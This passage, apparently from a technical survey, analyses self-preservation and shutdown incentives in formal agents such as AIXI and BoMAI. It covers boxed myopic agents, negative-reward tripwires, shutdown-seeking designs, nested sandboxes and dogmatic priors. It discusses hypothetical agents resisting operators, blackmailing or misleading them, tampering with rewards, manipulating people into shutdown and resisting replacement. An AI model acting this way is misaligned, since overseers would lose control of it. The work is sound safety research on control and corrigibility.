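An agent with a short horizon has less to lose by dying, so a designer could weaken self-preservation by limiting the horizon. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) defines a universal agent with such a limit, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence). BoMAI's life is divided into episodes of m steps, and during each episode it maximizes the undiscounted sum of that episode's rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. H in the rule above can therefore never exceed m, and nothing that happens after the current episode, including BoMAI's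 destruction, affects the value it maximizes.

BoMAI is designed mainly to prevent power-seeking rather than self-preservation. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2021), in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, argue that if AIXI could take over the world and set its own reward to the maximum, it would find a policy for doing so and carry it out. A short horizon alone does not rule this out, because an agent with an internet connection might accomplish a great deal in m steps. BoMAI therefore runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who reads its messages on a screen and types in observations and rewards. If the operator presses the button that opens the door, the episode finishes before the door moves, and BoMAI gets a reward of 0 for each remaining step. Its actions can affect the outside world only once the operator has left, and by then the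 episode's rewards are final, so power over the outside world could not raise them.

BoMAI values an open door the same as death, since every remaining step is worth 0. With 50 steps left at a reward of 1 each, it would give up almost 50 points to keep the operator from pressing the button. The episodes limit this incentive but don't remove it, and Cohen and colleagues accept that BoMAI may seek power inside the box. They also consider blackmail, in which BoMAI threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it high rewards. BoMAI has no reason to call off the threat, because it is indifferent to the outside world. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by doing nothing once he leaves. This reply is weaker if BoMAI has misled the operator about which of his actions would do the damage.

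BoMAI also has to learn what determines its rewards. The reward might be the number the operator types, or it might be the contents of a certain memory cell in the computer. If nobody has ever tampered with the cell, both explanations predict every reward correctly. But under the second, BoMAI could expect to gain by tricking the operator into starting some process outside that later changes the cell.

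Cohen and colleagues penalize memory use so that BoMAI favours the explanation without tampering. They multiply a model's prior weight by a factor β < 1 for every cell of memory the model may use to compute what happens during an episode. A model without tampering should need less memory, because it can treat the outside world as frozen until the episode ends, while a model of tampering has to simulate the outside world during the episode.

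They call a model benign if the rewards it predicts for an episode do not depend on outside events that the agent's actions in that episode cause. Their safety theorem concerns the probability that, from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model. As β approaches 0, this probability approaches 1. The proof relies on several assumptions:

- BoMAI's list of models includes the true environment.
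- Every sufficiently accurate model that is not benign needs more memory during an episode than the true environment does.
- Nobody has tampered with the computer.

The room must also work as designed and let no information out while the door is closed.

The assumption about memory is the hardest to check. To support it, Cohen and colleagues examined agents that performed above the median on the leaderboard for OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks, and found that memory use grew with the size of the environment. This makes it plausible that modelling more of the world takes more memory, but it is weak evidence for the assumption itself, which has to hold for every accurate model that isn't benign, including the most compact one.

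The theorem also covers only the long run. For the early episodes, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI will soon learn that an open door means no more reward, well before it knows enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. Nobody can test this by running the agent, which they describe as "wildly intractable". The theorem also doesn't address survival. BoMAI's indifference to being deleted between episodes follows directly from its objective, which also gives it a reason to resist deletion during an episode.

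### Negative rewards as a tripwire

A designer could change the offset instead of the horizon. Martin and colleagues suggest using the offset to build a tripwire, Bostrom's term for a mechanism that shuts a system down when it shows signs of dangerous ability. Most tripwires require someone to specify in advance what the system must not do, and Martin and colleagues doubt that such a condition could withstand a sufficiently intelligent agent. They tentatively propose giving the agent negative rewards instead, which would make it suicidal. Once it became competent enough to destroy itself, it would do so rather than improve itself towards superintelligence.

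The offset formula shows how such an agent could be useful until it can affect how long it lives. Until then, all its policies have the same discounted lifetime, so the negative offset doesn't change which policy it prefers, and it does its task exactly as it would with positive rewards. Its behaviour changes only once it can shorten its life, and nobody needs to predict which new ability will let it do so.

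The horizon affects how sensitive the tripwire is. Let the agent earn −s per step. An attempt at self-destruction costs k points in lost work and succeeds with probability q. The attempt is worthwhile if:

q × H × s > k

With s = 0.2 and γ = 0.99, the rest of the agent's life is worth −20. An attempt to die that loses 2 points is worthwhile if its chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. With γ = 0.9, the rest of the agent's life is worth only −2, so the same attempt is never worthwhile. A short-sighted agent could therefore become very capable without setting off the tripwire. A patient agent sets it off earlier, but will also accept larger losses in order to die.

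Martin and colleagues acknowledge that a suicidal agent would be a safety risk in itself and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is "a significant design challenge".

### Shutdown as the only final goal

The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, take up that challenge by proposing AI systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such a system needs what they call an unfriendly environment, where it cannot shut itself down until it either completes useful work or develops a dangerous ability. If developers fear the system will learn to hack, they can lock its shutdown button in a safe that opens only if someone breaks cryptographic codes, and offer the system access to the button in exchange for completed tasks. If they fear it will get onto the internet, they can put the shutdown procedure on a website. A system that acquires either ability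 would use it to shut itself down.

Goldstein and Robinson see two further advantages in giving a system the goal of shutting itself down. First, shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing. A developer could specify it as computing use below some threshold, for example. Second, a system that has shut down can do nothing more, which rules out what they call entrenchment, where a system keeps using resources to make sure of its success, as in Bostrom's paperclip example. The system could still take precautions before shutting down, such as disempowering people so that they can't interfere. Goldstein and Robinson reply that this would give people a chance to stop it, so a prompt attempt at shutdown is more reliable. Their reply is convincing when an easy attempt is likely to work, but less so when the system expects to get only one try.

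They suggest teaching the goal by giving a system a large reward in training whenever it presses a shutdown button. They recognize that the system might come to value the button itself, and then disable the shutdown mechanism so that it can press the button and stay on. One remedy they mention is to build the goal deeper into the learning process, and they cite the negative rewards of Martin and colleagues. A universal agent receives the reward for pressing the button as a percept, so it has to stay on long enough to receive it, and if it can survive each press it has a reason to keep pressing. With negative rewards, the agent has no positive reward to stay on for, and it gains only by ceasing to exist.

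*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) identifies a related failure in agents that treat useful steps towards a goal as goals in themselves. If people want such an agent to shut down, it may come to value the steps towards shutdown for their own sake, which gives it a reason to stay on and keep taking them. AIμ could not make this mistake, because it maximizes the true reward by definition, but a system that learns its values in training might.

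It also matters whether the shutdown is permanent. Goldstein and Robinson observe that an AI seeking temporary shutdown might set up defences to protect itself while it is off, and they expect one seeking permanent shutdown to have less reason to entrench itself. A universal agent's steps are exchanges with the environment, so a pause does not count as death. If engineers restart the agent with its history intact, it receives the next percept as if there had been no pause. An agent with negative rewards that expected a restart would therefore gain nothing from the button and would have a reason to prevent anyone from switching it back on.

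### Dangerous exits and pressure on people

Some ways for an AI to get itself shut down are much worse for everyone else than pressing a button. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI with access to a bomb, which might destroy itself along with many people. They also worry that an AI that regards all its copies and similar versions as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure they are all off. This worry is in tension with one of their own arguments for the proposal, that after each shutdown developers can learn from the failure and try again with a new version. An AI that counted the new version as itself would see that plan as an obstacle to its goal.

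An AI might also build other AIs to help with its tasks, and these helpers might not seek shutdown themselves. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them safe because, like human designers, it faces the risk that a badly designed helper will do something unpredictable. But the AI cares about its helpers only insofar as they affect its shutdown, so it has no reason to care whether they harm people after it is off.

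The best-known objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that a system that seeks shutdown has an incentive to manipulate people into switching it off. Goldstein and Robinson separate the complaint that the manipulation might hurt people, which would make the system unsafe, from the complaint that it might succeed so often that the system is useless. They treat both as signs of a badly designed environment. If a system meant to draw cute animals produces disturbing images to get itself switched off, for example, its developers can change the incentives for the next version.

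One such change is a "slow shutdown". When the system misbehaves, its operators reduce its computing power until it is almost off but can't speed up the shutdown. How well this deters misbehaviour depends on the horizon. Suppose honest work earns a shutdown after 50 steps, while misbehaviour leads to one after 200. With γ = 0.99, the agent keeps about 61 per cent of the value of an immediate shutdown by working and about 13 per cent by misbehaving, so it works.

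This depends on people being willing to leave a misbehaving system on. They might do that if it only produced unpleasant pictures, but if it started causing serious harm, they would probably cut the power at once. A system that could predict this would have a reason to cause serious harm. Goldstein and Robinson could answer that a nearly powerless system is no more dangerous than one that is off, so its operators lose little by waiting. The deterrent then works only if the operators believe this in an emergency and the system believes that they do.

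Goldstein and Robinson also suggest avoiding the problem by using shutdown-seeking systems only during development. Developers would use them to check that their methods are safe, and then deploy systems whose goals give them no reason to manipulate users into switching them off. They concede that the deployed systems would no longer have the tripwire.

### Two sandboxes and a button

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) tries to make shutdown the easiest way out for an AI. He places the AI inside two nested sandboxes, which are closed computing environments. The outer one is as strong as possible, while the inner one is weak enough that any ability that would worry the developers should be enough to escape it. Between the two is a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button. For example, the developers could create a public website and shut the AI down as soon as anyone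 visits it. An AI that gained free access to the web, or learned to talk a person into opening a page, could then turn itself off within moments. To detect manipulative ability earlier, the developers could also let the AI open the inner sandbox by solving puzzles about other people's thoughts that are easier than manipulating someone.

Unlike Goldstein and Robinson's basic design, this one can give the AI a secondary goal of being helpful if it fails at its first goal, shutting down. Conitzer worries that the AI might spend all its time trying to escape. The tripwire calculation suggests that he is right to worry if shutdown takes strict priority, because then no amount of lost work outweighs even a tiny chance of success. He thinks developers can make it optimal for the AI to give up after a short while and get on with its task. With a moderate negative offset, the AI would give up once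 q fell below k/(H × s), but the tripwire would also fail to detect abilities that give the AI only a small chance of escaping.

He also describes ways an AI that wants to be off could still cause harm. It might delay shutting down while it changes the world to make a successful shutdown more likely. It might reason that similar AIs elsewhere will act as it does, and stay on to help them shut down in the hope that they will help it too. Or it might fail to shut itself down for years while people come to depend on it, and then succeed. For that reason he prefers puzzles that an AI solves either immediately or never.

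Conitzer sets out what a proof of safety would need. He describes each AI by a list of its abilities and their levels, and makes these assumptions about every dangerous combination:

- Some strictly lower combination is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers will test an AI between those two levels before they build a more capable one.
- That AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button.
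- The developers will then stop building stronger AI.

It follows that nobody ever creates a dangerous AI, because an earlier one would have shut itself down and ended the series. Conitzer calls the assumptions "rather strong" and uses the argument mainly to show where the design could fail. Only the condition that the AI presses the button directly concerns its attitude to death. The others require developers to foresee every dangerous ability, avoid sudden jumps between versions, and stop when the button works. He expects the last condition to be hard to meet, because a company whose product keeps switching itself off could strengthen the inner sandbox until the product stays on.

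## What changes when death is valued differently

The thresholds for AIμ all assume that death is worth 0, which follows from adding up rewards. An agent with another kind of goal has no such sum, so its designer must decide how to value a history that ends. Wyeth and Hutter worked out several ways to do this. Designers of ordinary reward-maximizing agents have the same options, and their choice determines whether negative rewards lead an agent to seek death.

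### Utility for a whole history

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function that assigns one number to each complete history of actions and percepts. They do this partly for safety, because an agent that maximizes reward may seize power to secure it, whatever rewards its makers hand out. A designer might therefore prefer to specify the goal directly. That goal need not involve rewards. Laurent Orseau's knowledge-seeking agents, for example, value surprising percepts.

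A complete history can go on forever or stop after a finite number of steps. If we read the semimeasure loss at each point as the probability that the history stops there, a semimeasure determines exactly one ordinary probability measure over both kinds of history. The agent's value is then its expected utility under that measure.

The perilous environment shows what this involves. One action pays 1 safely, while the other pays 2 but first exposes the agent to a 50 per cent risk of death. If the agent always takes the risk, its possible histories begin like this:

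| Steps survived | Probability | Discounted reward collected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 1.75 |

Multiplying each row's probability by its reward and adding the results gives 2/3, the same value as the standard formula. But a designer can now choose the numbers in the last column. They could subtract 10 from every history that stops, or add a bonus for stopping early, and the agent would maximize the new numbers just as well.

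The main restriction is that the utility function must be continuous, which means roughly that histories that agree for long enough have nearly the same utility. Without continuity, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter give the example of an agent that earns an undiscounted reward of 1 − 1/t if it first takes a certain action at step t. The agent should take the action eventually, but it would always do better to wait one more step.

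Continuity also excludes one kind of intrinsic survival goal. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to every infinite history and 0 to every history that stops. A history that stops after a million steps matches some infinite history until then, yet their utilities differ by 1, and the difference would be the same after a billion steps. A goal that gives each further step of survival a smaller weight, such as 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, is continuous. The guarantee that a best policy exists therefore covers agents that value longer survival in this way, but not agents that care only about living forever.

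### Missing probability as ignorance

Wyeth and Hutter also question whether a history that stops should count as death. We can instead treat a program that produces no further output as a model that makes no prediction about the next percept. The missing probability then measures ignorance about what comes next.

In the earlier example, the red, green and blue lights have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0. On this reading, one of the three lights will certainly appear, but the agent does not know how to divide the missing 0.1 among them. The probability of red could range from 0.5 to 0.6, that of green from 0.3 to 0.4, and that of blue from 0.1 to 0.2. Mathematicians call the set of all ordinary probability measures that fit such limits a credal set. The expected reward ranges from 0.65, if blue gets all the missing probability, to 0.75, if red gets it.

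To compare actions, the agent needs a single number from this range. Wyeth and Hutter study the lowest one, which they calculate with the Choquet integral, a tool from the theory of imprecise probability:

worst-case value = min over p of E_p(u)

Here u is the utility function, E_p(u) is its expected value under p, and p ranges over every ordinary probability measure that gives each event at least as much probability as the semimeasure does. The agent chooses the policy with the highest worst-case value. If a history stops, the agent effectively assigns it the lowest utility that any continuation could bring.

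If the lowest possible reward is 0, the worst continuation is a reward of 0 forever, so a history that stops is worth the reward already collected, just as it is on the death reading. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the two readings always give the same value in this case. Most work on AIXI uses rewards between 0 and 1, so its results usually hold whether the missing probability means death or ignorance.

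Solomonoff normalization is another way to handle ignorance. It divides each light's probability by the total, 0.9, which gives 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 and an expected reward of about 0.72. The agent then relies only on the programs that still make predictions.

### The perilous environment under three readings

Suppose that the possible rewards are 0, 1 and 2, although the perilous environment pays only 1 and 2. Playing safe involves no missing probability, so it is worth 1 on every reading. The value of always taking the risk depends on the reading:

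death worth 0: 2 × 1/3 = 2/3

worst case: 2/3 + 0 × 2/3 = 2/3

normalization: 2 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …) = 2

The 1/3 is the risky policy's discounted lifetime. In the worst-case calculation, the 0 is the lowest possible reward, and the 2/3 is the expected discount weight of the steps after the history ends. Lowering every reward by 3 makes the safe action's reward −2, the risky action's reward −1, and the lowest possible reward −3. Playing safe then has a value of −2 under every interpretation.

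death worth 0: −1 × 1/3 = −1/3

worst case: −1 × 1/3 + (−3) × 2/3 = −7/3

normalization: −1 × 1 = −1

| Reading | Original rewards: safe, risky | Choice | Lowered rewards: safe, risky | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death worth 0 | 1, 2/3 | Safe | −2, −1/3 | Risky |
| Worst case | 1, 2/3 | Safe | −2, −7/3 | Safe |
| Normalization | 1, 2 | Risky | −2, −1 | Risky |

The agent changes its choice only when death is worth 0. Under the other two readings, every step has some reward, whether or not the programs still make predictions, so lowering the rewards by 3 lowers the value of every policy by 3. Theorem 8, in which negative rewards make AIμ choose certain death, therefore assumes both that the missing probability means death and that the value of death stays at 0 when the other rewards change.

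On the worst-case reading, an agent never prefers certain death to an alternative, because certain death is worth the lowest possible reward at every later step. The agent avoids it whenever it has a better option, even if all its rewards are negative. Negative rewards would therefore not make such an agent destroy itself, so the tripwire that Martin and colleagues proposed would fail.

This caution depends on which rewards count as possible. In Wyeth and Hutter's original example, these are only 1 and 2. The worst continuation then pays 1 at every step, exactly as much as playing safe, so the agent loses nothing by risking its life:

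value of always taking the risk = 2/3 + 1 × 2/3 = 4/3

The agent now takes the risk, although the environment still gives the same rewards. More generally, if the agent assigns value d to each step after the history stops, always taking the risk is worth 2/3 + 2d/3, which exceeds the safe value of 1 when d is above 1/2. A designer could therefore make a worst-case agent more careful by extending its reward scale down to −10, even if it never receives a reward that low.

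Normalization makes the agent ignore the risk of death. If the risky action killed the agent 99.9 per cent of the time instead of half the time, always taking it would still be worth 2. If an action is certain to kill, normalization divides zero by zero, so the action's value is undefined. AIXI avoids that problem because its mixture gives every percept some probability. But the value of a deadly action then depends entirely on the programs that predict a next percept, however little weight they have.

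### Whether missing probability means death

Martin and colleagues defend interpreting missing probability as death on two grounds: an agent can't act without percepts, and semimeasures can represent any sequence of death probabilities. These points show that missing probability can represent death, but not that AIXI's does, and there are reasons to doubt that it does.

A program can stop making predictions even when nothing threatens the agent. Suppose a short program predicts that a robot's camera image will stay the same for 10,000 steps and then enters an endless loop. If the image does stay the same, the program keeps a share of AIXI's weight, but at the next step that share no longer goes to any prediction. On the death reading, that share counts as a chance that the robot dies at step 10,001, even though the program contains no information about any danger to the robot.

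AIXI could also foresee the destruction of its hardware while the probabilities it assigns to its next percepts still sum to one. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think that the game is simulating him. An agent that models the world this way might correctly predict that a falling anvil will crush its computer and still expect percepts afterwards, such as a black camera image or a view of a world in which its buttons no longer work.

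The value of being crushed would then depend on the rewards the agent predicts along with those percepts. If engineers had built the reward channel to read 0 when it loses power, an agent with negative rewards could still prefer destruction. That preference would come from how the engineers encoded the signal, and normalizing the agent's probabilities would not remove it.

The same paper applies earlier theorems about Solomonoff's universal predictor, which assigns probabilities to sequences of symbols much as AIXI's mixture assigns them to percepts. In one kind of sequence, bits come in pairs and the second bit of each pair copies the first. An adversary picks the first bits so that no program can compute the sequence. A person would soon notice the copying, but for some of these sequences the predictor never fully learns it. The probability it gives to the correct second bit keeps falling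 below some fixed level that is less than 1. After normalization, that probability does approach 1.

Together, these theorems imply that the wrong bit's probability shrinks towards zero, because normalization preserves the ratio between the two bits' probabilities. Only missing probability can therefore be keeping the correct bit's probability from approaching one. If missing probability is interpreted as the chance of death, the predictor keeps assigning at least some fixed probability to the sequence ending at the next bit, although the sequence never ends. Treating the missing probability as ignorance and discarding it leads to better predictions.

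These theorems don't settle the question for AIXI. They concern a predictor that treats actions and percepts as one sequence, and they assume that an adversary chooses the actions. Nobody knows whether an agent using this predictor would ever choose such actions itself. Wyeth and Hutter also think the positive result is unlikely to extend to environments that involve chance.

Even if missing probability does mean ignorance, an agent need not assume the worst. Wyeth and Hutter acknowledge this and suggest looking for a form of normalization with a better philosophical justification. An agent can't plan for what it can't predict, which is a reason to expect an ordinary outcome there, worse than where it can plan but not the worst possible. With possible rewards of 0, 1 and 2, an agent that expected the average reward of 1 after the predictions stopped would take the risk in the perilous environment,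 because 1 is above the threshold of 1/2.

The worst-case reading has a mathematical advantage. Suppose a slow program finally prints a percept with a reward of −1. If death is worth 0, the program's share of the probability used to count as 0 and now counts as −1, so the estimated value falls. On the worst-case reading, that share already counted at the lowest possible utility, so a new prediction can never lower the estimate. Wyeth and Hutter prove that worst-case values can be approximated from below if the utility function is continuous, non-negative, and can itself be approximated from below. They point out that this does not directly improve the best known method of approximating AIXI. The result also has no bearing on whether missing probability corresponds to a machine being destroyed.

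### Goals that outlast the agent

People often want a machine to change something in the world, such as the number of paperclips or sick people, and the world continues after the machine is gone. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models agents with such goals. It divides the universe into regions and defines an agent's utility as the sum of the values of the regions' final states. Every plan ends with the agent halting in all regions, and halting does not itself reduce utility.

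An agent like this has a reason to survive only if its survival makes the final state better. Benson-Tilsen and Soares include this condition in their version of Omohundro's argument. They write that a system that cares only about paperclips has a strong incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that its destruction would leave the universe with fewer paperclips.

Suppose an AI controls a paperclip factory, and its goal is for the factory to make as many paperclips as possible over the next 100 days. Under the AI, the factory makes 100 a day, or 10,000 in all. Engineers propose to shut the AI down permanently and install a successor. The replacement would leave the factory idle for five days.

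If the successor can make 150 paperclips a day:

paperclips if the AI stays on = 100 × 100 = 10,000

paperclips if the engineers replace it = 150 × 95 = 14,250

Being shut down would serve the AI's goal better than continuing to run. If the engineers hesitated, helping them shut it down would still serve that goal, even if the AI lost up to 4,250 paperclips by doing so.

If the successor can make only 80 a day:

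paperclips if the engineers replace it = 80 × 95 = 7,600

Shutdown would now mean 2,400 fewer paperclips, so the AI has a reason to prevent it. But instead of fighting the engineers, the AI could help them improve the successor, since replacement would be worthwhile if the successor made more than about 105 paperclips a day.

Unlike the factory AI, AIμ would oppose both replacements if it earned one point for each paperclip. It receives no percepts after it is shut down, so the successor's paperclips would be worth nothing to it. The factory AI doesn't satisfy Omohundro's premise that the future value will not come about unless the system itself survives, because replacing it with the better successor produces more of that value.

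A longer horizon makes AIμ more reluctant to be shut down if its rewards are positive. For the factory AI, it can have the opposite effect. Over N days, where N is at least 5, the gain from installing the better successor is:

150 × (N − 5) − 100 × N = 50 × N − 750

The gain is positive only if N is greater than 15. An AI that counted only the next ten days' paperclips would resist the better successor, because the faster work could not make up for the idle days in that time. Replacement by the slower successor loses paperclips over any horizon, and the loss grows as the horizon lengthens.

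The successor must also share the AI's goal. Suppose the engineers might use it to make staples instead, so that it makes 150 paperclips a day with probability q and otherwise makes none. Replacement is then worth 14,250 × q paperclips, which exceeds 10,000 only if q is above about 70 per cent. An AI that thought q was lower than this would resist being replaced, even by a successor that was better at the job.

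Bostrom suggests that for some purposes one might identify advanced software agents by their final goals rather than their bodies or memories. By that standard, the old AI would survive being replaced by a successor with the same goal. The factory AI doesn't have to settle whether replacement counts as death, since it needs only the two totals.

As with Omohundro's chess robot, adding a constant to the utility of every outcome doesn't affect the AI's choice. But a goal can favour shutdown even when there is no successor. An AI whose only goal was to minimize the factory's power use would have a reason to switch itself off, because its computer uses electricity.

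Goals about the world are harder to give to a universal agent. Wyeth and Hutter's utility functions apply to the agent's own history, and paperclips that a successor makes after the agent's last percept are not part of it. The three readings therefore have different consequences for the factory AI, if we suppose that percepts stop when the engineers shut it down:

- On the death reading, a designer can give each history that stops a utility equal to the total number of paperclips to expect, given what the history records. If it records that the engineers have a better successor ready, that total can be 14,250.
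- On the worst-case reading, the agent assumes that the factory makes no paperclips after the shutdown, since that is the worst continuation, and so it rejects even the best successor.
- Normalization leaves out the cases in which percepts stop, so the successor's work never enters the calculation.

The death reading makes the suicidal result possible, but it is the only one of the three that lets the agent give credit to a successor. The designer's estimate determines the amount of credit, and the agent can never check that estimate against what happens after its shutdown. If the designer assumes the successor will make 150 paperclips a day and it makes only 50, the agent will accept a replacement that cuts the total from 10,000 to 4,750.

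## Theorems for agents that must learn whether they can die

A learning agent can't learn from its own death, just as the factory AI can't check what happens after its shutdown. AIμ doesn't have this problem because it knows from the start how likely each action is to kill it. AIXI has to estimate those risks from experience, which includes only actions it survived. It can therefore still fail to protect itself when it has good reason to stay alive.

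### Survival as evidence of safety

Martin and colleagues prove three theorems about AIXI's estimate of its own risk of death, which they take to be the semimeasure loss in its mixture ξ. They call an environment safe if its loss is always 0 and risky otherwise, and they assume that ξ includes the true environment μ. Theorem 9 shows that if μ is safe and computable, AIXI's estimate of the risk approaches 0 with probability 1, whatever actions it takes. In the limit, AIXI and AIμ therefore agree about this risk.

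For a risky μ, the theorems compare it with its normalized version, μ_norm, in which nothing can kill the agent. Suppose that at each step μ kills the agent with probability 0.1 and otherwise shows a red or a green light with equal probability. Then μ gives each light a probability of 0.45, while μ_norm gives each 0.5. Whichever light appears, μ_norm predicted it better, so Bayes' rule shifts weight towards μ_norm:

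new odds of μ against μ_norm = old odds × (1 − L)

L is the risk of death in μ at that step. Since 1 − L is never above 1, the odds of μ can't rise (Theorem 10), and AIXI becomes more confident that it was never in danger as it survives more danger. Only the agent's death would count in favour of μ, and a dead agent doesn't update its beliefs. Martin and colleagues call this an observation selection effect.

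This inference is sound given what a survivor can observe. If 1,000 agents start in μ and another 1,000 in μ_norm, then after 22 steps all the agents in μ_norm are still alive, but only about 98 of those in μ are. A survivor that can't tell which group it belongs to should give μ a probability of about 9 per cent, and a Bayesian agent with equal priors does so. But the 98 survivors in μ now put their risk of death at the next step below 1 per cent, although it is still 10 per cent.

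By Theorem 11, if μ is computable and risky, then for any sequence of actions, AIXI's estimate of its risk of death approaches 0 over time "with μ-probability 1". Martin and colleagues add that this happens whatever the true risk is.

The guarantee "with μ-probability 1" is weaker than it seems, because a limit concerns only histories that go on forever. If the risk of death is a constant 10 per cent per step, the chance of surviving t steps is 0.9^t, which shrinks to 0, so the endless histories together have μ-probability 0. Any claim about those histories, even the claim that AIXI becomes certain it is about to die, then holds with exceptions of probability 0.

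The theorem is vacuous under μ unless the agent has some chance of living forever. If the risk of death is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, that chance is 1/2. But then the true risk also approaches 0, and so does AIμ's estimate. The same happens in every such case, because an agent can't have a positive chance of surviving forever unless the risks it faces approach 0.

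The proof supports the more informative statement that AIXI's estimate of the risk also approaches 0 with probability 1 under μ_norm, where every history is endless. Martin and colleagues start with the expectation under μ of the squared differences between the predictions of ξ and μ_norm, summed over all steps. They bound it by the expectation of the same sum under μ_norm, which is at least as large and is at most ln 2 × K(μ_norm). Because this bound is finite, the differences approach 0 with probability 1 under μ_norm.

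This means that if agents in μ face a 10 per cent risk of death at every step, whatever they have seen, almost all those that survive long enough will put their risk of death close to 0. This is because the survivors have seen the same mix of percepts as agents in μ_norm. Normalizing AIXI's probabilities would make it ignore the risk of death from the start. Without normalization, AIXI comes to ignore the risks it keeps surviving, even if its missing probability does mean death.

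### When a learning agent drops a precaution

A small calculation shows how this changes behaviour. Suppose that a learning agent gives equal prior weight to a safe world and a risky one. It receives a reward of 1 at every step it survives, and in the risky world each step carries a 10 per cent risk of death before the reward arrives. The discount weights are γ, γ², γ³ and so on, with γ = 0.9, so they add up to 9. A permanent precaution, such as an armoured casing, would remove the risk at a cost of 0.05 per step. The casing isn't available at first, so the agent has to run the risk for a number of steps. It then chooses between always using the casing and never using it:

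value of always using it = 0.95

value of never using it in the safe world = 1

value of never using it in the risky world = (0.81 + 0.81² + 0.81³ + …) / 9 ≈ 0.47

If w is the weight the agent gives to the risky world, never using the casing is worth about 1 − 0.526 × w. This value exceeds 0.95 when w is below 9.5 per cent.

| Exposures survived | Weight on the risky world | Value of never using the casing | Choice |
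|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.737 | Use it |
| 10 | 26% | 0.864 | Use it |
| 21 | 9.9% | 0.948 | Use it |
| 22 | 9.0% | 0.953 | Do without |
| 44 | 1.0% | 0.995 | Do without |

In the risky world, AIμ would use the casing no matter how long it had survived, because using it has a value of 0.95 and going without it has a value of 0.47. The learning agent has the same rewards and the same incentive to survive, but it goes without the casing after 22 exposures. If it is in the risky world, it will collect nine more rewards on average before it dies.

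A longer horizon makes the agent keep the casing only slightly longer. With γ = 0.99, it gives up the casing after 28 exposures, and no discount factor delays this further. A patient agent has more to lose by dying, but it also expects the casing to reduce its reward over more steps.

The same kind of learning could weaken a tripwire based on negative rewards. Suppose an agent receives a reward of −0.2 per step with γ = 0.99, so the rest of its life is worth −20. It finds a method of self-destruction, and each attempt reduces its reward by 0.5. At first it considers two possibilities equally likely: the method works 10 per cent of the time, or it never works. An attempt is worthwhile as long as the agent gives the first possibility a probability above 25 per cent. After 11 failures that probability is 24 per cent, and the agent stops trying. If the method does work 10 per cent of the time,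 about three agents in ten will survive all 11 attempts and give up.

If the casing were available from the first step, the agent would use it immediately. It would then never learn whether its world was risky, and its weight on the risky world would stay at 50 per cent. Whether the same agent ends up careful or careless therefore depends on whether it had to run the risk before it could avoid it.

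### The cliff

Martin and colleagues make a similar point with an agent at the edge of a cliff. The agent can stay, which is always safe and always brings the same percept, or jump, which brings certain death. As AIXI keeps staying, its estimate of the risk of staying approaches 0. But an agent that stays receives the same percepts whether the cliff is deadly or harmless, so the relative weights AIXI gives these two possibilities never change. AIXI can therefore become sure that it will live forever while still believing that a jump might kill it.

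Martin and colleagues say that AIXI will never jump, but this depends on its prior. Suppose staying pays 0.6 per step. The agent gives probability p to a world in which jumping leads to a reward of 1 forever, and the remaining probability to a world in which jumping is fatal:

value of staying = 0.6

value of jumping = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

The agent jumps if p is above 0.6. By Theorem 7, AIμ would not jump, because it knows the cliff is deadly. AIXI stays back only if it initially assigns a high enough probability to the cliff being deadly, or has learned about falls another way, such as by watching objects break.

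### Priors that dictate what AIXI does

AIXI's prior favours short programs, but a program's length depends on the programming language, formally the universal Turing machine that runs it. This choice matters little for pure prediction, because changing the machine adds at most a constant to the number of errors. But Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the choice can determine almost everything AIXI does.

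Their main construction is the dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow a policy π that someone has chosen in advance. It works for any computable policy:

- Take an ordinary universal mixture ξ and a small number ε.
- Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, ν sends it to "hell", a reward of 0 at every step forever.
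- Give AIXI the new mixture ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

The new mixture still gives every environment on the list some positive weight, so it counts as universal. While the agent follows π, ν and ξ make identical predictions. No percept can therefore count against ν, and its share of the agent's belief stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, that is about 99 per cent. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then:

value of following π = the value that ξ gives to π

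value of doing anything else ≤ 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.01

AIXI therefore sticks to π as long as it expects more than 0.01 from it. It can risk trying something else only when its prospects under π are so poor that it has little to lose.

When death is worth 0, hell has the same value as death. The environment ν could kill the agent for disobedience instead, and AIXI would behave the same way. AIXI therefore follows the policy because of the same incentive that normally keeps it away from danger.

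The policy can be fatal. Suppose π is "stay at the edge for nine steps, then jump". The ordinary mixture ξ gives this policy some positive value at every point, because some programs on the list predict rewards after the jump, so we can choose ε below that value. With the resulting prior, AIXI jumps at the tenth step because it believes that staying would almost certainly be worse. Its rewards are never negative, but Theorem 7 doesn't apply because it concerns an agent that knows the cliff is deadly.

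A dogmatic prior could also make AIXI leave its off switch alone, if π were a policy of never touching the switch. The prior's designer would have to write π as a program in advance, and ε would have to stay below the value AIXI expects from following π, even when shutdown seems close.

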